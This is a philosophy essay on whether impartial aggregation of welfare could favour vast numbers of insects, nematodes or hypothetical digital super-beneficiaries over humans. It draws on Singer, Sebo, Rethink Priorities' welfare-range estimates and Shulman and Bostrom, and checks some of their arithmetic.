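# Would impartial ethics ever put humans first? Non-human welfare and the case for accepting unwelcome verdicts

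## What does it mean to weigh human and non-human interests impartially?

Modern moral philosophers tend to agree that ethics must be impartial in some way, so that nobody's good matters more merely because of whose good it is. Many also hold that at least some animals have moral standing, meaning that they count morally for their own sake. If both views are right, and we should judge outcomes by adding up everyone's gains and losses, the total may favor other beings over humans. Animals vastly outnumber people, and there could one day be beings whose lives go far better than any human life. Some philosophers accept that verdict. Others give humans extra weight, defend open loyalty to their own kind, or take the verdict as proof that the theory behind it is false.

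A runaway trolley is approaching a fork, with a human stranger on one branch and a colony of ten million ants on the other. A bystander at the lever has to choose which way to send it. Nearly everyone would spare the human without calculating. An impartial evaluator, someone who ranks the two outcomes without regard to who is doing the ranking or which side that person belongs to, may well reach the same verdict but can't assume it from the start. The evaluator has to know whether ants feel anything, how much each ant loses by dying, how much the stranger loses, and who else the deaths will affect, from the stranger's family to any animals that live off the ants. These are factual questions, though very hard ones. The evaluator also has to decide, as a moral matter, whether an ant's loss counts for as much as a human loss of the same size, and whether ten million small losses add up to a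 large one.

### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known view about losses of the same size comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, the opening chapter of his book *Animal Liberation*. His principle of equal consideration of interests gives the interests of every being an action affects the same weight as the like interests of any other being. Singer starts from human equality. Humans differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and even in their capacity for pleasure and pain, so he concludes that equality is a prescription for how to treat people, not a description of them. Since that prescription doesn't depend on anyone's talents, a pig's lack of talent is no reason to exclude it. In another chapter, *Equality for Animals?*, he argues that anyone who accepts the principle as a basis for relations among humans is committed to accepting it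 for relations with other species too. He uses the term speciesism, by analogy with racism, for giving an interest more or less weight because of the species of the being that has it.

Weighing human and non-human interests impartially does not require treating humans and animals the same way. In Singer's example, concern for American children means teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may mean no more than leaving them with other pigs where they have enough food and room to run.

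Impartiality also doesn't make all lives equally valuable, because it requires equal weight only for like interests. If a stranger would lose forty years of friendships and plans and an ant would lose some weeks of foraging, their interests in staying alive are not alike, and an impartial person can weigh them differently. Lives also differ in what they do for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses William Godwin's 1793 case, in which Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid are in a burning building and there is time to save only one. Godwin saves the archbishop because thousands will gain from his writing, and he would do the same if the chambermaid were his own mother. A Kantian will doubt that Godwin treats her as an equal, but he gives her interests full weight and also counts those of the archbishop's many readers.

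An obvious objection is that nobody can compare suffering across species. Singer concedes that the comparisons are imprecise but replies that they don't need to be precise. Even if people stopped hurting animals only where the human interests at stake were certain to be far smaller, they would still have to change their diets, farms, zoos and many of their experiments. This is a good reply where the gap between the interests is wide. It helps much less in the trolley case, where the answer depends on exactly how the suffering compares, which nobody can measure.

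### What "impartial" can mean

Bernard Gert's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, ties impartiality to a group and a respect. A person is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if it has no influence on her actions in that respect which members of the group gain or lose by them. A professor can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among job candidates in judging their merit, and these are quite different practices. Likewise a doctor who is scrupulously fair among human patients may have no view about ants at all. For the trolley, the group has to be every being with welfare. Even with the group fixed, the word covers at least three ideas:

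- *Neutrality of standpoint*: the ranking of outcomes is the same from every evaluator's standpoint, whether the evaluator is the stranger, the bystander or a visiting Martian.
- *Equal weight*: like interests get like weight, whoever has them. This is Singer's principle.
- *Anonymity*, as economists call it: swapping who occupies which position, so that one individual has the other's gains and losses and vice versa, leaves the ranking unchanged.

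A moral view can rank interests the same way from every standpoint without giving them equal weight. Suppose a racist holds that the well-being of one race objectively matters more, and that everybody ought to agree, including the people his view disadvantages. According to the encyclopedia entry, his judgements could satisfy a minimal reading of the requirement that moral judgements be universal. But his view fails both equal weight and anonymity. A view on which human interests count ten times as much, and on which a Martian judge ought to agree, has the same formal structure, whether or not it is equally objectionable.

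Suppose a woman believes that she must not commit a murder even to prevent five murders by other people. She may weigh all the potential victims' interests equally, and it may make no difference to her who they are. But the outcome in which she is the murderer ranks worse from her standpoint than from anyone else's, so she gives up only neutrality of standpoint. A rule that weighs all like interests equally but awards exact ties to humans is neutral in this sense, because every evaluator can apply it with the same result. It fails anonymity, however, because swapping the parties changes who wins the tie.

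Anonymity has stricter and weaker versions. *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (Nebel, 2024) gives an example with a hundred people. In one distribution, person 1 has 100 units of welfare and the others have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. In the alternative, person 1 has 1 unit and the others have 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 100. The same hundred levels of welfare occur in both, so the two are equally acceptable under a strict version of anonymity. They are also equally acceptable under simple addition, since each totals 5,050. But in moving to the alternative, person 1 loses 99 units while everyone else gains one, and many people think preventing one severe harm matters more than preventing any number of slight ones.

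Nebel argues that their preference need not be favouritism, because they would protect whoever stood in person 1's place. On his account, impartiality requires only that swapping people's places in both options at once does not change which option is chosen. This seems right, and it implies that someone in the trolley case who denies that ten million small losses can together outweigh one human death is not, for that reason alone, biased towards humans.

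Applying the test across species raises a problem, because Nebel's proof assumes that any individual could have any other individual's welfare levels, and an ant presumably could never have a human's. The swap then requires imagining an ant unlike any real one, and people who think that species matters can object that they learn nothing about real ants from it.

### A formula for comparing options

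Most of the dispute fits into one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{value of an option} = \sum_{\text{kinds of being}} N \times p \times \Delta w \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of beings of a given kind that the option affects, and $p$ is the probability that they are sentient, meaning they can feel and so can fare well or badly. The change in each one's welfare if they are sentient, measured on a human scale, is $\Delta w$, and $s$ is a status weight. Philosophers call this summing aggregation. Indirect effects need no separate term, because the sum also includes the other beings whose welfare changes, such as the stranger's family or Fénelon's readers.

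The last two terms are easy to confuse. Schukraft (2020), in *How to Measure Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status*, defines an animal's capacity for welfare as how good or bad its life can go, and its moral status as the degree to which its experiences or interests matter morally. Capacity limits how large $\Delta w$ can be, and status is $s$. So "an ant counts for less than a human" might mean that an ant has little to lose, which Singer can accept, or that an ant's loss matters less than a human loss of the same size, which he can't. Equal consideration sets $s$ to 1 for every being. Human primacy, the view that human interests outweigh like interests of other beings, sets $s$ higher for humans than for any other being, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan lets it vary with a being's mental capacities.

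Suppose the stranger in the lever case has forty good years left and $s$ is 1. Leaving everyone else aside, the ten million ants outweigh the stranger if the expected loss per ant, $p \times \Delta w$, is more than a ten-millionth of forty years, or about two minutes of good human life. If the chance that ants are sentient is one in ten, each ant, if sentient, would have to lose the equivalent of about twenty-one minutes.

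Nobody knows whether it does. Budolfson and Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, observe that large-scale policy analyses almost never include animal well-being. They attribute this partly to prejudice, but increasingly to the lack of good methods for placing it on the same scale as human well-being. The formula does not supply the missing numbers, but it helps to locate a disagreement. Someone who spares the stranger because ants probably feel nothing, or because an ant that dies loses the equivalent of a few seconds of human life, does not disagree with impartial addition. But anyone who would spare the stranger even if each ant lost the equivalent of an hour has to change $s$ or stop adding.

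### Helping, creating and replacing

The trolley case is a choice about whom to help among beings who already exist. A donor who divides money between poor people and caged hens faces the same kind of choice.

Choosing which beings to create is different, because $\Delta w$ then has to stand for the welfare of a whole life compared with no life at all. It isn't obvious that this comparison makes sense. Nebel's framework allows non-existence as an honorary welfare value but leaves open whether it is comparable with the others. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) takes its name from the verdict that a vast population of small animals can be better than a smaller human one. Sebo adds that humans are already shaping future populations, whether they like it or not, since farming, deforestation and development all change how many small animals will live.

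Because farming creates animals, giving them a higher status weight can also lead, unexpectedly, to breeding and eating more of them. Espinosa and Treich (2020) model a world in which humans eat animals, and treat antispeciesism as the weight on the animals' welfare in a utilitarian sum. In their model, more antispeciesism increases meat consumption if and only if the animals' lives are worth living.

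Replacement combines the two, since one population dies out and another takes over its land, food or energy. Under the formula, its value is what the newcomers gain minus what the existing beings lose. But the possible objections differ from case to case. Someone who thinks that making happy beings is morally neutral can resist most verdicts about creation and replacement, but this view gives them no grounds for objecting in the trolley case. If they think instead that killing is wrong whatever the gain, they can resist violent replacement, but they still have to say whether a slow and peaceful replacement would be acceptable.

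It also matters whether humans lose to an individual or to a crowd. Ten million ants together might outweigh the stranger, though no single ant does. A super-beneficiary, a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into its own welfare, could outweigh the stranger alone. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, argues that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in a paper on digital minds (minds that run on computers), appear to conflate the two cases. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but their first reason for expecting them is that digital minds would be quick and easy to copy. Easy copying is a reason to expect many digital minds, not evidence that any one of them would get more welfare out of a given resource than a human does. The post allows that the mistake may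 only be a misplaced subsection, but the distinction matters because refusing to add up small losses stops the ants from outweighing the stranger and doesn't stop the super-beneficiary.

### Utilitarians and everybody else

Sebo describes classical utilitarianism as a combination of three claims. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Totalism holds that a world is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains in total. Maximizing act consequentialism holds that an action is right if and only if it brings about the best result available. Together, these claims imply that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain, no matter whose, with no special protection for humans.

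As Sebo points out, any moral theory with a duty to help others, or a duty not to harm them, faces a version of this problem, even if it isn't utilitarian, because people can sometimes help or spare a few large animals or a great many small ones but not both. The bystander faces such a choice. Either the stranger or the ants will die, and she can't apply a duty not to harm that extends to ants until she has some view of how much an ant's death matters. She could reply that the stranger has a right to life and the ants have none. That would settle the case, but it is itself a claim about moral status that needs a defence.

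### Biting the bullet

If like interests get equal weight and the right choice is the one with the greatest total, then, given enough sentient ants with enough to lose, the bystander ought to send the trolley at the human. Someone convinced of both principles will conclude that the human should die, while someone certain that the human should not die will conclude that at least one of them is false. Both arguments are valid and rely on the same conditional, so logic alone does not determine which to accept. The two people differ over which of their other beliefs they hold more firmly.

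To bite the bullet is to keep a theory and accept a conclusion of it that seems wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists do this by accepting that morality makes extreme demands on everyone, and some by accepting that apparently unjust acts can be right when enough is at stake.

Sebo accepts this conclusion too, at least in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that self-interest, speciesism and insensitivity to large numbers would make people resist this one even if it were correct. If he is right about these biases, people's resistance is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, though that is not evidence for the theory. Someone who would rather reject a premise has to choose which one, and the choice has consequences well beyond ants. Rejecting hedonism may let her deny that human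 and ant well-being are comparable at all. Rejecting totalism lets her deny that the world with the most pleasure is the best one. Rejecting maximization lets her accept that the ants' survival would be the better outcome but deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

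## Can very many small animals outweigh humans?

Earth has about ten quintillion insects (10^19) and about eight billion people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how little it takes to turn those two numbers into a moral problem. They need one ethical premise, that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain. They also need a scientific premise, that insects have at least one millionth of an average human's capacity for such states. Multiplying gives

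$$10^{19} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{13}$$

so the insects together have as much capacity for welfare as ten trillion humans, about 1,250 times the number now alive.

If someone doubts that insects feel anything and puts the chance that they do at 10 percent, the expected total is still 10^12 human equivalents, about 125 times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reach a similar ratio by imagining a citizens' panel that gives each species seats according to its numbers and its likelihood and degree of sentience. Insects would have about a hundred seats for every human seat.

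The insects' total is so much larger that most of the inputs could be badly wrong without reversing the comparison. The two totals are equal if an average insect has a little under one billionth of a human's capacity, after discounting for the chance that it feels nothing. The count of 10^19 is rough, but an error of a factor of ten would not change either result. The 10 percent is only illustrative, though not generous. The philosopher Jonathan Birch classes all adult insects as "sentience candidates", meaning that there is a realistic possibility they are sentient and policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore it. He does not include insect larvae, because their central complex, a brain structure, is not fully developed.

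The one-millionth figure has the least support. Nobody has measured it, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong claim only that something like it is not unreasonable.

Insects' short lives don't call for a further discount when comparing populations alive at the same time. A field that always holds a thousand ants contains a thousand ant-years of experience every year, whether each ant lives for a week or a decade. But the ten trillion figure measures capacity, which is only a limit, so every insect's life could still be close to neutral. Also, nobody ever has to choose between all the insects and all the humans.

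### How much can a small animal feel?

Welfare scientists can often tell whether one pig is doing better than another, but they have no accepted way to compare a pig's welfare with a chicken's, let alone a person's. The best-known attempt to develop one is the Moral Weight Project, which the research organization Rethink Priorities ran from 2021 to 2023. The philosopher Bob Fischer led it and edited the resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024).

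The project's central idea is the welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at a given time. Multiplying the range by lifespan gives capacity for welfare. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, an animal with half a human's range and a ten-year life has one sixteenth the capacity of a human who lives eighty years.

The researchers assumed hedonism and gave equal amounts of welfare equal weight. They couldn't measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so they started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as signaling what is good or bad for an animal, helping it compare unlike options, or helping it learn. They searched the literature on 11 farmed species for over 100 traits that might accompany more intense feelings according to at least one theory. One such trait is reversal learning, the ability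 to switch from a behavior that is no longer rewarded to one that is. They put the findings into several models, ran simulations to get a range of results, and adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient at all. They also partly corrected for the chance that some animals experience time faster than humans do.

These are some of the published estimates, on a scale where a human is 1:

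| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's 0.332 compares the intensity of welfare at a moment and leaves out lifespan, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities illustrates the intended use with a hypothetical hen whose welfare range is a tenth of a human's. In a cage she is halfway down the negative part of that range, and in a cage-free barn she is a quarter of the way down. If both species' ranges are symmetrical around zero, a year in the barn instead of the cage gains her the equivalent of 0.025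 years of healthy human life, so forty hens would together gain the equivalent of one year.

The estimates are so uncertain that a shrimp might feel nothing or might have a wider welfare range than a human. Still, on this method, the one millionth used in the insect calculation looks low. The black soldier fly's median is 13,000 times as large, and even the silkworm's is 2,000 times as large. It would be a mistake to apply either figure to all 10^19 insects, because the team studied a few farmed species and many wild insects may be much simpler.

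Expected-value calculations should use the means of these distributions, which are higher than the medians for most of the species, though not for pigs and chickens. One version of the project's technical tables, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives shrimp a median of 0.029 but a mean of 0.19, because a small chance of a very large range pulls the mean up. The book's means are higher still for the smaller animals, at 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies, while pigs get 0.44. Much of the roughly ninefold gap between the book's shrimp figure and the earlier median is the difference between a mean and a median. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method did not change. He stands by the project's headline claim, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones, but expects the numbers to keep changing.

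There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Heather Browning argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that the data alone cannot settle how welfare compares between species. If an injured shrimp reacts less than an injured pig, it may be in less pain, or it may be in the same pain and show it less. Observers see only the reaction, so they must assume something about how similar the two animals are before they can draw a conclusion.

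The scoring also has problems. Rethink Priorities marked each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees. They also found few studies showing that an animal *lacks* a trait. They accept that this may justify cutting the estimates by a quarter or a half, but not by 90 percent. They find it implausible that bees outrank salmon, but left the result alone because they had no principled way to correct it.

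A more basic worry is that counting traits tends to produce moderate numbers. An animal with five of a hundred traits scores about 0.05 on a simple count, and hardly any animal could score as low as a millionth, whatever it feels. Reversal learning may show how flexibly an animal learns from pain without showing how much the pain hurts. Rethink Priorities argue in *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* that dropping hedonism would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories.

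Neuron counts are the obvious alternative and produce very small numbers, but it is doubtful that they measure feeling. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a being with one millionth as many has 86,000. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and an animal could have many neurons for vision or memory and few for pain. Rethink Priorities adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

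Weighting by neuron count wouldn't put humans ahead in any case. Sebo cites an informal estimate that Earth has between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons, most of them spread roughly evenly among small land arthropods (insects and their relatives), fish and nematodes (tiny worms). Eight billion people have about 7 × 10^20 in total. If the arthropods have a third of Earth's neurons, they have roughly 50 to 500 times as many as all humans combined.

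Both approaches assume that species differ in how well their members can fare. Faria (2024), reviewing Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, points out that we first have to settle whether they do. If an ant's best possible life were as good for the ant as a human's best life is for the human, and both counted equally, two ants on the track would outweigh the stranger.

### The repugnant conclusion, with ants

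Even if welfare could be measured perfectly, many people would deny that tiny amounts of it could add up to outweigh a human life. They react the same way when all the lives are human. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit observed that if we judge populations by their total welfare, then for any population of very happy people, there is a better one that is much larger and in which everyone's life is barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

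Sebo approaches the question through repeated doubling. Suppose we must choose between a million people with a million units of pleasure each and two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose the second. They might then prefer four million people with 999,998 units each, then eight million with 999,997. Each step doubles the population and takes one unit from everybody, until each person has one unit left. Sebo writes that even this last population has nearly twice as much pleasure as the one before it.

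That isn't quite right. If each person has $w$ units before a step, the step multiplies the total by

$$2 \times \frac{w-1}{w}$$

The ratio of the new total to the old one starts at 1.999998. It falls to 1.8 when people have ten units each and to about 1.33 when they have three. At the last step, from two units to one, the ratio is exactly 1, so twice as many people share the same total. Someone who cares only about the total should be indifferent to that step.

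The mistake does not weaken the argument. The final population is a number with more than 300,000 digits, and its total pleasure is far greater than the trillion units at the start. Tripling the population instead of doubling it would make the last step an improvement.

Sebo's rebugnant conclusion replaces the large human population in Parfit's repugnant conclusion with ants whose average welfare is low but positive. If the ants have more total pleasure than a small, happy human population, and all else is equal, a view that adds up pleasure favors creating the ants.

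The conclusion about ants uses the same arithmetic as Parfit's, but the two aren't equally hard to accept. Parfit's large population bothers people partly because its members seem deprived, since a human life could contain so much more. An ant with a good ant life lacks nothing that an ant could have. But accepting the conclusion about ants means trusting an estimate of their welfare as well as the addition, whereas people have at least some idea of what a human life barely worth living would be like.

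Schwitzgebel takes a more extreme case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* in his blog post *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025). A character in the novel breeds "yayflies", insects whose adult life is a few hours of overwhelming joy. Suppose there is only a 0.1 percent chance that yayflies are sentient and that each, if sentient, gets a millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime. Suppose also that the resources that sustain one human for a day could produce a hundred million yayflies, which at a thousandth of a gram each would together weigh 100 kilograms. Over a human life, rounded up to 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

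$$0.001 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{5} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{4}$$

or ten thousand human lifetimes' worth. The post gives the answer as a thousand, a slip in the multiplication that makes the case look weaker than it is.

### Pascal's bugging

A one-in-a-thousand chance is small, but people insure their houses against less likely losses. Sebo thinks the real test is an astronomical number of beings that each have an astronomically low chance of being sentient. He calls the resulting problem Pascal's bugging, after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

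In Sebo's version of the original puzzle, a mugger asks for $10 today and promises to return $20 tomorrow. Anyone who thinks the mugger will probably break the promise should refuse. But if the mugger keeps raising the promised sum, and it grows sufficiently faster than the victim's trust shrinks, the expected return eventually exceeds $10. Under standard decision theory, the victim should then pay.

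The same argument can be made with microbes instead of money. However small the chance that they are sentient, and however little welfare each would then have, a large enough number of them would have more expected welfare in total than any human population. Sebo points out that the same calculation applies to a tiny chance of creating a huge number of happy people in the distant future. In that case the unlikely part is that the people will ever exist, since they would certainly be sentient if they did.

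His example is the nematode, which has about 300 neurons. If nematodes together have a third of the neurons in the informal estimate, there are between 10^20 and 10^21 of them. If each has a billionth of a human's capacity for welfare, which is less than its share by neuron count, then whether nematodes outweigh humanity depends on how likely they are to be sentient. For *C. elegans*, the most studied nematode, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a median probability of 0.4 percent and a mean of 6.8 percent. Using the median, nematodes amount to between about half a billion and four billion human equivalents, fewer than the number of people. Using the mean, the range is 8 to 76 billion, which matches humanity at the low end and far exceeds it at the high end.

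A 7 percent chance that nematodes are sentient is far higher than the mugger's probability, so a rule against acting on tiny probabilities would not justify ignoring them. Birch is more cautious and classes nematodes as a priority for investigation, a step below sentience candidates. The problem of tiny probabilities applies more clearly to beings such as bacteria, for which almost any estimate would be a guess. Sebo thinks it rash to put even their chance of sentience at zero, because nobody can directly observe another being's experience. He finds it more plausible that the expected welfare of microbes, despite their numbers, is too low to outweigh that of animals. The number of microbes on Earth is also limited, whereas the mugger can name any sum. That limit disappears once the choice includes populations that someone might create in the future.

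Standard expected-value reasoning counts every probability, however small, and treats a small chance of a large benefit as equal to a certain benefit of the same expected size. If there is a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, someone who spends a large sum on helping them has perhaps a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing for them, because insects' nervous systems are alike enough that probably either most of them feel something or most of them don't. Expected-value reasoning treats this gamble as no worse than certainly helping a tenth as many.

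Some people would rather be cautious than maximize expected value. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, a cautious person gives up 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500, even though the expected loss is only 5. But caution doesn't clearly favor either choice at the trolley lever, because the bystander could be cautious about killing ten million ants that may suffer, or about killing a human for the sake of ants that may feel almost nothing.

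### Are small animals' lives worth living?

Even if we simply add up welfare, creating more insects improves the world only if their lives contain more pleasure than pain. The main reason to doubt that they do is infant mortality. Many small animals have a great many young, most of which die early, a pattern biologists associate with r-selection. If a female insect lays 200 eggs and the population is stable, on average two of her offspring survive to breed. The other 198 die first, and those that hatch may starve, dry out or be eaten. Oscar Horta and other philosophers conclude that nature probably contains more suffering than happiness, and Sebo grants that large populations of small animals may be more likely than small populations of large ones to have negative welfare overall.

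The answer depends on how long and how badly the young suffer, as well as on how many die. Suppose each of the 198 suffers for one minute as it dies, and the survivors' pleasures are as intense as that pain. Each survivor then needs 99 minutes of net pleasure to make up for the deaths, which seems quite possible. If the young take a day to starve, each survivor needs 99 days, and many adult insects don't live that long. Hardly anyone has evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Pleasure and pain may also differ in intensity, since being eaten alive could easily be far worse than a meal is good.

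Many of the young may also die before they can feel anything. An egg presumably can't suffer, and Birch's doubts about larvae apply here too. If 180 of the 198 die as eggs or undeveloped larvae, there are only 18 painful deaths, and each survivor has to make up for nine of them. This reply is plausible, but it depends on when in development sentience begins. The *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* tables give silkworms, which are larvae, a mean probability of sentience of about 8 percent, so their deaths still carry some weight in expectation. Larvae that can feel may also enjoy some of their lives, as a caterpillar might if it eats leaves for two weeks before a bird finds it.

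In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded from an evolutionary model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. He and Zach Groff found an error in the model in 2019, and the corrected version leaves open which predominates. This removes one argument for the pessimistic view without supporting the optimistic one. Infant mortality is still a reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment in species whose young can feel and die slowly, but it is a weak reason where most of the young die before they can feel.

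If most of these lives are bad, their large numbers strengthen the case for preventing them. Sebo applies this to climate change, which might produce a world with more small animals and fewer large ones, since warmer climates tend to favor small bodies. If the small animals' lives are good, a hotter planet could be a real case of the rebugnant conclusion, with lower average welfare and a higher total. If their lives are bad, the same change would make things much worse. Either way, if small animals have more expected welfare at stake than humans and other large animals, the effects on them mostly determine whether climate change is good or bad, at least on a utilitarian view and leaving aside longer-term effects.

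The objection that wild insects have bad lives therefore counts only against creating more of them. It doesn't apply to yayflies, whose breeder designed them to be happy, and it doesn't restore priority to humans when we are choosing whom to help. By the same arithmetic, ten quintillion insects whose lives are mostly painful would have an even stronger claim to help than ten quintillion contented ones, if anyone knew how to help them.

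## Can beings with far better lives than ours outweigh humans?

Insects could outweigh humans only in large numbers, because no single insect has much to gain or lose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined beings that could each outweigh humans alone. These "utility monsters" gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If the right act is whichever one produces the most utility, everyone should sacrifice everything to such a monster. Nozick found this unacceptable and considered it an objection to utilitarianism.

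According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), Parfit replied to the utility monster objection that we can hardly picture a single life with millions of times the value of the best human one. A vast population is easy to imagine, and adding up its welfare gives much the same result. If he is right, horror at the monster is weak evidence that such a life could not outweigh ours, since people may be picturing a greedy creature instead of a life of immense value. But such a life would be easier to imagine if it were long instead of intense. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain for a thousand years would have a million years of experience, as much as 12,500 people living to eighty.

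Shulman and Bostrom consider the word "monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiaries" instead. A being might gain more than others from the same help simply because it is in terrible pain. One commenter on the web essay *Humans are utility monsters* imagines an innocent creature that suffers unimaginably unless someone gives it five dollars. Few people would refuse. The problem arises when the amount rises, or more such creatures arrive, until nothing is left for anyone else.

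### Do humans already play the monster?

The essay argues that humans have always treated themselves as a utility monster. People planning a hydroelectric dam don't add up the losses to the squirrels in the valley it will flood. The essay roughly estimates that ants alone outnumber humans by more than a hundred thousand to one. Many people who reject Nozick's monster also believe that it would be wrong to wipe out humanity to save any number of nematodes, because humans are so much more intelligent and emotionally complex. The essay argues that anyone who believes this should have the opposite complaint about utilitarianism, that it might *not* favor the superior being if there were enough nematodes.

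This is a good argument against holding both beliefs, though it leaves open which one to give up. Humans may also not be utility monsters in Nozick's sense, since his monster gains more than its victims lose. A person who eats a hen gains a pleasant half hour, while the hen may have spent months suffering in a cage. If her welfare range is anywhere near a third of a human's, as Rethink Priorities' median suggests, she may have lost more than the person gained. An impartial calculation would favor a super-beneficiary, but it might not support people in treating animals as though humans were utility monsters.

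### How a mind could get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Some depend on a particular theory of welfare. Besides hedonism, there are preference theories, according to which people fare well when they get what they want, and objective list theories, according to which goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people in a way that doesn't depend wholly on their attitudes.

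| Route | What would be different | Theory of welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Software is quick and easy to copy | Any, but copying adds minds without making each one better off |
| Cost of living | A mind needs less energy and fewer goods than a human body | Almost any |
| Subjective speed | A mind has more experience in each calendar year | Any on which more life can mean more welfare |
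| Balance of pleasure | A mind spends more of its time in pleasant states | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure |
| Range of pleasure | A mind has pleasures more intense than any human's | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure |
| Cheap preferences | A mind has wants that are very easy to satisfy | A preference theory |
| Strong preferences | A mind has wants stronger than any human's | A preference theory, plus a way to compare strength between minds |
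| Objective goods | A mind has more knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | An objective list theory, or perhaps one based on flourishing |
| Size of mind | Some size other than ours yields more welfare for its cost | Any on which welfare can vary with size |

Cost of living is the least controversial route, because anyone who cares about digital minds and has a limited budget must care what each one costs. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. That figure is hypothetical, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper at all.

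Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times as fast as people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, eighty years of experience would take about a month. But a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, so speed adds little experience per unit of hardware. Speed still matters because it lets one individual use far more resources, whereas even a very rich human can't buy more than one year of experience per year.

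Evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, and a designed mind could feel more pleasure than we do in two ways. First, its pleasures could last longer. Hunger limits our enjoyment of food and boredom wears away most other pleasures, but engineers could leave those limits out. Second, its pleasures might be as strong as our worst pains, or stronger. Evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to breed, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much.

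*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* doubts that the maximum intensity of experience differs between conscious minds. Even if the maximum is the same for all of them, a mind could do much better than a human by spending most of its life near it. But a mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist can call that an excellent life, but it's a poor one on an objective list theory that requires a balance of goods.

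A programmer could easily give a mind a wish that would always be satisfied, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Such easily satisfied wants are hard to take seriously, and some preference theorists exclude them as unreasonable, along with a person's obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead choose respectable wants, such as the desire for love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources.

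Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Standard utility theory measures how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with other things it wants. Multiplying all its utilities by a million doesn't change its choices. We therefore need a common scale to claim that a digital mind wants something a million times as strongly as a human does. Giving every agent's preferences the same total influence would provide one, but it would mostly rule out superhuman strength, and it might give a digital thermostat as much say as a person.

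Objective goods have no obvious limit at the human level. A digital mind could know more than any person, carry out more intricate plans, and begin life with perfect moral motivation. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that digital minds could far surpass us on the Aristotelian view, which holds that a being flourishes by realizing its own nature, because it's unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

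Because there are so many routes, super-beneficiaries look possible on most popular theories of welfare. But the routes aren't independent. If no computer can be conscious, both routes that rely on pleasure fail, and many people would then doubt that digital minds have any welfare.

### Is a human-sized mind the best size?

The scaling argument concerns size alone. Suppose that a budget $B$ pays for minds that cost $c$ each, and that a mind of that cost has welfare $W(c)$. The budget buys $B/c$ minds, so

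$$\text{total welfare} = B \times \frac{W(c)}{c}$$

and the best size is the one with the most welfare per unit of cost.

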